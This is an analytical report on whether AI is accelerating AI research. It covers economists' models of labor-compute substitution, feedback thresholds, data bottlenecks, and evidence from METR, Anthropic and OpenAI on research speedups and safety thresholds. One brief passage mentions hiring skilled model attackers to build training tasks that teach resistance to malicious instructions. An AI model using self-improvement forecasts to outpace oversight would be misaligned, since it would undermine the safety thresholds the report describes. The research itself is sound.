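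The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages and a company quadruples its compute per researcher. The quantity quadrupled when the price halved, so σ is 2. But suppose frontier training runs also became eight times larger. A frontier-sized experiment then costs four times as much relative to wages, and the company can run only half as many per researcher. The quantity halved when the price quadrupled, so σ is 0.5.

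Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first uses better data, but if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result.

The weakest data are on research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was a third as large as training compute at every company and in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments, one of the two inputs in the second version, constant. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. It probably did, if the OLMo models are any guide, since development took a much larger share of the computing for OLMo 3 than for the earlier ones. The data also count all employees rather than only researchers, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

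Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that both sides of the debate rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare how much the teams achieve. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they'd make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

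### Whether experiments can shrink

Much of the case for a low elasticity of substitution between labor and compute rests on estimates from other industries. Critics at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that with this value, and equal weights for labor and compute, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does today.

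Davidson, who wrote the note, thinks that limit is implausibly low. Unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could stop unpromising experiments early, design better ones and optimize every part of the code, and he doubts the combined speedup would be less than tenfold. He also notes that the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold in most such studies, while an intelligence explosion would raise it by many factors of ten. The studies also counted workers without measuring whether they were becoming smarter or faster. These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't provide a better one. Davidson's own range for σ, 0.83 to 1, comes mostly from conversations with AI researchers and from thinking through what they could do with abundant help.

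Davidson also objects that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In the formula above, doubling both inputs doubles output whatever σ is. Compute would then no longer be a fixed input, and the elasticity would matter much less.

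This works only if researchers can learn what they need from models that stay the same size or grow slowly. If they need experiments near the frontier, better algorithms don't help, because the frontier model gets larger or better at the same rate. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew much faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. That seems to rule out a strict need for frontier-sized experiments. It is weaker evidence about fixed compute, because total compute was growing rapidly over that period.

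Davidson seems to give the most weight to the objection that there may be several routes to much more capable AI, and an explosion needs only one that doesn't depend on compute-heavy experiments. Better harnesses, for example, might be enough. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

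### When progress sustains its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ and instead ask how strong the whole feedback loop is, in which better algorithms lead to better models, which lead to more research and then to still better algorithms. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when that compute halves.

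Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. This has two effects on how fast people and AI systems find further improvements:

- A direct effect of *a* percent. This is below 1 if ideas get harder to find, because the same research effort then produces a smaller percentage gain.
- An effect through better models. Capability rises by *d* percent, each percent of capability raises research effort by *c* percent, and each percent of research effort raises the rate of improvement by *b* percent. The total is *b × c × d* percent.

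Growth accelerates if the rate of improvement rises by more than the 1 percent that efficiency has already gained:

a + b × c × d > 1

Subtracting *a* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *a* gives

b/(1 − a) × c × d > 1

The first factor, *b*/(1 − *a*), is the return to research. The second is how strongly research effort responds to capability, and the third is how strongly capability responds to efficiency. The condition covers each kind of bottleneck, since a shortage of chips, people or data would lower one of the factors.

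The return to research can be estimated from past growth in efficiency and research effort. When efficiency grows at a steady rate *g*, the rate of improvement also grows at *g*. If research effort grows at rate *h*, then *a*g + *b*h = *g*, so the return, *b*/(1 − *a*), equals *g*/*h*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

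The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Models trained with more compute score higher. If better algorithms help as much as more compute does, the third factor is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points.

The condition is then 1 × c × 6.5 > 1, so each ECI point must add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research effort by 15 percent.

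The observed speedup per point seems to be below the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speedup from using Claude, or about 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have taken about a twelvefold speedup.

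At 9 percent per point, the three factors multiply to about 0.56. When efficiency triples, research effort rises about 1.9-fold, but effort would have to triple for the next tripling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last. In this calculation, AI speeds up research, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### How fragile the 9 percent is

Most known errors in the 9 percent figure make it too high. The fourfold speedup is the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an exaggeration. It also covers only people's work, while a company's research effort includes compute. A twofold speedup would reduce the figure to about 4 percent per point.

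But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If all of the speedup had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, so their result doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Another estimate, which counts all stages of training, has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. This would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, which the observed 9 percent would exceed. Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the threefold a year assumed in the calculation, the return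 is lower and the threshold is higher.

A second way to estimate how much research effort rises with AI capability makes acceleration look harder. Based on studies of the trade-off between training and running models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers of the old quality. But AI researchers account for only a share S of a company's research spending, so one point adds between 0.15S and 0.3S to research effort. For research effort to rise by 15 percent, that share would have to be about half at the higher value and at least the entire budget at the lower one. However, the studies are from 2023 or earlier, and no company has published its share.

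### The reproduction number

Burtsev's reproduction number, R, has a similar threshold. R is the strength of the feedback from better AI to better research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Burtsev splits the feedback into two factors: how much a better model could raise research productivity, and the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment. If capability is measured by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, R equals the product in the economists' condition. With their numbers, R is about 0.56.

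In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, a feedback loop with R below 1 still multiplies the effect of a lasting outside boost by 1/(1 − R), or about 2.3 at R = 0.56. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that R has passed 1. R could also be above 1 while progress is still slow, because amplification begins gradually and may at first be too weak to see.

Burtsev adds two points to the economists' condition. First, research gets harder as an approach nears its limits, so R eventually falls back below 1 unless someone finds a new approach. Second, companies learn from each other. If two companies each have an R of 0.6 from their own improvements and each gains another 0.5 from the other's, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Measurements at a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

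### Two conditions instead of one

The calculations so far treat research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers equal a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match one of the field's best researchers. Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. AI progress can then help by letting AI do tasks that only people could do before, or by getting more work out of each chip on the tasks AI can do.

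An intelligence explosion requires AI to become more efficient at tasks it can already do and to learn new ones. With efficiency gains alone, the remaining human tasks limit progress. If AI only learns new tasks, the same number of chips has to cover more and more work.

Each kind of progress has its own return, which must be above 1:

efficiency return = growth in work per chip / growth in research effort

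capability return = shrinkage of the human-only share / [(1 − σ) × growth in research effort]

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. To estimate how quickly the human-only share shrinks, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work, and the capability return is 3.45.

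Both returns meet their conditions at these values, but the efficiency return only barely does. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. Uncertainty about efficiency growth mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

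This result looks more favorable to an explosion than the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, but the two aren't directly comparable because Tadepalli leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments. The model covers only whether AI can do the thinking that research requires. Its capability estimate also assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, but some short research tasks may stay hard for a long time.

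### Improvements that need scale

All these estimates depend on how fast algorithms have improved, and assume that they would have improved as fast on a fixed number of chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. According to an earlier estimate, language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of those years.

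The innovations tested together gave less than a tenfold gain. Including published estimates for other innovations, such as better data, brought the total to less than 100-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have overstated the result, since changes that should have given a 21.7-fold gain by that method gave only 7.9-fold in combination.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help more at larger scale. The most important was the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that nearly all current language models use. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the leading design before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If that trend continues to the compute levels of 2023, an early Transformer has a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size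 and the amount of training text contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and innovations that help equally at every scale contribute a factor of 2.6.

These figures multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and the first two account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. The large figures are extrapolations from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, so a small error in the trend could change them a lot. The experiments also cover innovations only through 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning. But the main finding, that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, is visible in the experiments themselves.

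The growth of compute may therefore have produced much of what looks like progress in algorithms. Suppose a company trains a larger model of the same design every year. Its algorithms seem to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but show no improvement when compared with an ordinary Transformer. If compute stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop too.

Gundlach and colleagues' total implies that efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year at the frontier, which raises the acceleration threshold from 15 percent per ECI point to about 23 percent. At small scale, efficiency grew only about 1.5-fold a year, which would put the threshold at around 40 percent. Their finding also weakens the argument that researchers can manage with small experiments, because some of the best ideas may look mediocre until they are tested with a lot of compute.

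Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favored large scale. In the most extreme case they consider,

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until someone buys more chips.

But they offer another explanation for the history. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so researchers looked for methods that worked well at large scale and had little reason to look for ones that got more out of a fixed amount. The search could shift to those other methods if chips stayed scarce or AI systems were told to improve themselves on fixed compute, as it already has in academic laboratories with small budgets. This reply is reasonable, and it means we can't tell from the history what would happen on fixed compute. But it doesn't show that the other methods exist, or that they'd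 be as easy to find.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that the estimated return to software research would halve if algorithms would improve only half as fast with training compute held constant, and that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion. The highest central value in Tadepalli's list of published estimates, Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, would then fall to 0.95.

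### Running out of useful data

Better data may also account for much of the measured progress in algorithms, since a model trained on better text needs less compute to reach the same performance. People wrote or selected most of that data, and AI systems that replace human researchers would have to produce the next improvements in data themselves.

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, presents the case for a data bottleneck. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, told the site that much of AI research depends on skills nobody has written down, such as judging which experiment is worth running or keeping a very large computing cluster going. Developers could record people at work, but Reed expects that they would need months of recordings, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays would add up to years.

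Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring) for AI companies. He said experts are the main constraint. To build tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions, his company needs people who are very good at attacking models, and few are available to hire. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need huge numbers of expert examples in every field.

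Davidson also wrote Forethought's reply, in which he treats the quantity, quality and coverage of data as separate problems. He isn't worried about quantity, because more efficient algorithms need less data by definition, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is a harder problem. Until now, developers have improved data by filtering out bad text or paying experts to show how they work. Neither method can produce examples better than the best human work. To go beyond that level, AI systems would have to create the examples themselves. For instance, a system could think about a problem for a long time, then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. AlphaGo Zero used search to do this in Go. Davidson thinks the approach will work in other areas too, but more slowly and with more compute.

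The coverage problem comes from AI's own discoveries. Current models can work with the Transformer because their training data includes millions of explanations and programs that people have written about it or with it. If an AI system invents a replacement, the next model's training data will contain little about it. AI could fall behind human researchers again each time it changes the field, until it can learn new ideas from a few examples or write enough training material itself. Davidson calls this setback a "paradigm tax".

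Davidson argues that both problems would slow an explosion without stopping it, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. In the example from the section on Good's argument, the first three doublings of research speed took 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If data problems make each doubling take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. The doublings still get shorter, and the whole series takes 72 months instead of 48. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

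The weak point is the assumption that the added difficulty stays constant. If data made the first doubling no harder, but made each later one a third harder than the one before, every doubling would take 12 months and the acceleration would disappear. That could happen if good examples became much harder to check as they moved beyond human ability. The self-training experiments give some reason for concern. Loops worked best where a program could check the answers, and models that graded their own output tended to level off after a few rounds. AI research is partly checkable, because a training run produces a score, but each check uses compute, which is already scarce.

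Davidson thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is a lot of training data for programming but much less for research judgment. Reed's objection is strongest before AI can do the researchers' work.

### Losses along the way

The losses in Nathan Lambert's "lossy self-improvement" are many small ones rather than one decisive shortage. His essay in Interconnects compares research with computer programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. By a rule known as Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work can be divided among n workers, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

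1 / [(1 − p) + p/n]

If 90 percent of a project can be divided among agents, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and 1,000 finish it 9.9 times as fast, but no number of agents can finish it ten times as fast. The remaining 10 percent might be time spent waiting for experiments or for a person to decide what to do next. Lambert points out that a researcher who can keep three or four agents busy may struggle with 30 or 40, and that few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day.

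Human attention would no longer be a limit if AI systems could assign the work well. But copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas, and adding more agents can't fix that. Some experiments with agents support this. Anthropic's agents in the weak-to-strong project soon converged on a few approaches unless people gave each a different direction, and METR's agents on the NanoGPT speedrun stopped making much progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

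Lambert also doubts that agents will manage research with many goals at once. He thinks more than 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, where improving one skill can easily damage another. RSI Arena is some evidence against him, since GPT-6 Astra trained an assistant that, after correcting for style, visitors rated about as highly as Nvidia's version. Still, the agents there used methods that people had already published. Lambert's main worry is that agents will keep refining existing methods without finding the next major one, and no experiment has yet shown agents finding such a method at the scale of a frontier model.

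He gives no measurements of these losses, so his forecast of nearly linear progress is a judgment. In the economists' terms, he predicts that research effort will respond less to capability as companies add more agents.

### When revenue buys the chips

The question at the start of this section held the number of chips fixed. In reality, better models also earn money that buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a longer version of their condition. Acceleration now requires that three terms add up to more than 1:

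- the research loop described above;
- the loop in which better models pay for more training compute and data;
- the loop in which better models pay for more experiments and more AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

With a research loop of 0.56, the total can therefore still reach 1 if the other two terms supply the remaining 0.44. The second term could even be enough on its own, without any progress in algorithms. With the same 6.5 for the effect of training compute, and ignoring data, it exceeds 1 if each ECI point raises the money available for compute by more than 15 percent.

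Nobody has a good estimate of that percentage. AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year, but some of the growth comes from customers discovering models that already existed. Investors have also paid for much of the computing, so the companies' spending depends on expectations as well as sales. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years, although on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

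The research loop and the economic loop also depend on different skills. A model that gets better only at optimizing training code can speed up AI research, but most customers won't pay more for it. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would appear first in programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check.

Steady growth in compute isn't enough to make progress accelerate either. If compute triples every year and algorithms also improve at a constant rate, progress is faster than with either alone, but it doesn't speed up. To accelerate progress, the economic loop has to raise the growth rate of compute each year, which means building chip factories, power plants and data centers at an increasing rate. Construction takes years, so this loop is much slower than one that only rewrites software. Local opposition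 can also stop construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

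## How far AI has sped up research inside AI companies, 2025 to 2026

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their programming tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but on average it had made them about 20 percent slower.

Kwa (2026), who works at METR, attributes this partly to inexperience with AI, and the models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The misjudgment is still a reason for caution, because much of what AI companies publish about their own speed comes from asking their staff.

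METR later surveyed a wider range of engineers and researchers, who estimated that AI roughly doubled their output. METR could not check this estimate with a new trial, because too many developers wanted to keep using AI. Kwa takes this as a sign that the benefit has become large. That seems likely, though people may also prefer AI because it makes the work less tedious.

### What Anthropic counts

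By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This figure overstates progress because it measures who wrote the code. If engineers spent as long explaining and checking the work as they once spent typing, Claude could write all of the code without saving them any time.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was also adding eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality. For example, AI tends to write longer code. In METR's trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use it.

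Some of the extra code also does work of little value. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it was presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

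Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. His simplest model is

researcher's output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and AI helps only with coding, output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.8. The answer hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work, as these cases from a more general version show:

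| Elasticity between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the first row, AI makes coding so fast that people spend most of their time on other work. In the last, code can replace most other work, so people code nearly all day. Under each combination, researchers produce eight times as much code and are almost three times as productive.

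The model assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. Kwa's rough central figure from the trial is that AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function. If so, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the researcher's speedup falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate of the speedup is 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

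The third figure is a self-estimate from Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

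Staff may also mean different things by "four times as much". In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a strict meaning, in which AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. An engineer who finishes four times as many small programs may have gained much less by this measure.

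Even a true fourfold gain for researchers would not make AI progress four times as fast, because research also needs compute. Greenblatt's rough formula is

pace of software progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, a fourfold gain in labor makes software progress 2.1 times as fast, and Kwa's 2.5-fold gain makes it about 1.7 times as fast. To double the speed of progress, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

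Anthropic also tested whether Claude can make research decisions. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, then asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. These results are informative about improvement between models but not about how models compare with people, because the test only included moments when the person had made a bad choice.

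### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026. Like lines of code, this ratio measures the amount of work but not its value.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

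A made-up example shows how such a rise could speed up research. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. With a 23 percent success rate, the average task takes 2.8 hours, which saves little time. At 46 percent it takes 2.1 hours, so the researcher completes about 40 percent more tasks than without the agent. The time saved grows faster than the success rate because the half hour of overhead stays the same.

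The real figures are harder to interpret because staff choose which tasks to give the agents. If staff choose harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate could understate progress. It could also overstate the effect on research if the tasks agents complete are less important.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but the figure suggests that the company considers the agents worth a lot of computing.

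### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI progress itself has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, METR staff examined internal records on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. Anthropic gave METR free access to its models but did not pay it.

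METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recent unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. People outside the company therefore see a weaker version of the trend.

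The result also depends on how one analyzes the benchmarks. METR's alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3.

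All of this concerns tasks with clear answers, where self-training also works best. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that nobody knows how well the finding applies to more complex work. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated, which makes the strongest models harder to compare.

METR guesses that AI's contribution accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life" there.

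Readers can't check the 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For example, METR could disclose that it had seen estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, but not what they contained. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

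Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of research before AI contributed much to it. The threshold applies only if AI is plausibly the cause of the increase. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the central estimate was just below two and the company considered it plausible that it had exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

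In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so calling it "just below" or "just above" two is mostly a choice of wording.

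### One speedup per company

A doubling in the pace of progress could also come from a new training method. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that change to AI agents, which were too weak at the time to have caused it. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in this way until late 2025.

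Each company has therefore sped up once, by roughly the same factor, at different times. The frontier isn't moving about four times as fast as before 2024, as it should be if AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the one from reasoning models. The blogger suspects Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer, since OpenAI's earlier speedup raises the pace before October 2025. It fits less well with METR's view that the causes have changed since then. The speedup could have begun with better reinforcement learning and continued because of AI assistance. METR saw internal evidence that the causes changed, but the public cannot check it.

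### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI really did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.)

Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each contributed half of the earlier growth. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two-thirds of the earlier growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and its cause.

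Better algorithms require both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so making progress two to three times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that the gain needed today is about tenfold.

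Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. That agrees with Cotra's estimate, but METR's trial is a good reason not to lean on it. (It is also about what the economists' 15 percent threshold would have required of Claude Opus 4.8, though stronger internal models would have to deliver more.)

### Tadepalli's objection: someone also bought more chips

Cotra's calculation assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a sensible company would increase this compute faster, because it becomes more valuable if researchers can produce twice as many ideas worth testing.

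In Greenblatt's formula, the benefit of one more unit of research compute is proportional to (L/C)^0.55, where L is labor and C is research compute. When AI doubles L, this benefit rises by 46 percent. If each unit of compute costs the same as before, the company should add compute until the benefit falls back to its old level, which happens when C has doubled too.

| What changes | Labor | Research compute | Pace of software progress |
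|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance only | × 2 | × 1 | × 1.46 |
| AI assistance and matching compute | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| AI assistance only, enough to double the pace | × 3.5 | × 1 | × 2 |

In the second row, labor multiplies the pace by 1.46 and compute by 1.37, together doubling it. Because these effects multiply, their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, where labor contributes 55 percent of the doubling and compute 45 percent. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 percent that METR credited to AI, which reduces AI's share to 44 percent and gives compute 36 percent. The other 20 percent still comes from other causes.

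According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, one Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in research compute. It also expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next 12 months. Tadepalli replies that this is because Anthropic can buy more.

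The weakest assumption is that extra compute always costs the same. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or divert them from training and paying customers, so each further unit probably costs more. If the price rises steeply, the company adds less compute and AI accounts for more of the joint effect. By Tadepalli's calculation, labor's share of that effect reaches 80 percent only if either the cost of another unit rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute, or Anthropic had made less than a third of the worthwhile increase in compute after a year. Tadepalli finds the second condition hard to believe of a company whose main decision is where its chips go.

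Tadepalli's argument still describes what Anthropic should have done, without showing what it did. If ideas get harder to find, the usual growth in compute only keeps progress at its usual pace, so the argument works only if research compute grew unusually fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that total compute spending has grown fourfold a year on average since 2023, but this doesn't show how fast research compute grew in any given year. The total includes the compute that serves customers, and Anthropic could have moved chips into research without spending more overall.

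METR may have attributed the effects of extra compute to AI, because the compute became useful only once AI could supply the ideas and code. That is a reasonable way to estimate how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI. The 44 percent figure is more relevant to self-sustaining acceleration, which allows no growth in compute. If compute grew along with labor, the doubling would imply two to three times as much research labor instead of Cotra's four to nine, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The lower range is close to what Kwa inferred from lines of code.

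### OpenAI's pretraining record

In late November, OpenAI published a second kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The figures measure how well each model predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code before post-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of the company but that shared safety measures are more urgent.

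Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, then perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, had been falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent a year.

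Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss usually takes more compute than the last. Something in OpenAI's pretraining clearly changed, and AI-assisted research is one possible cause.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied ideas people had already found, and trained larger models on chips it already had. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its research and chip supply kept growing. The model code-named Spud came out around March 2026, when the curve bends, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research arriving at once. The next large improvement came another five or six months later, long enough for a training run of three or four months.

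I doubt 13 data points can decide between the two explanations, and both may be partly right. If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog of ideas and unused chips runs out. If AI assistance is the main cause, the fast decline should continue or steepen.

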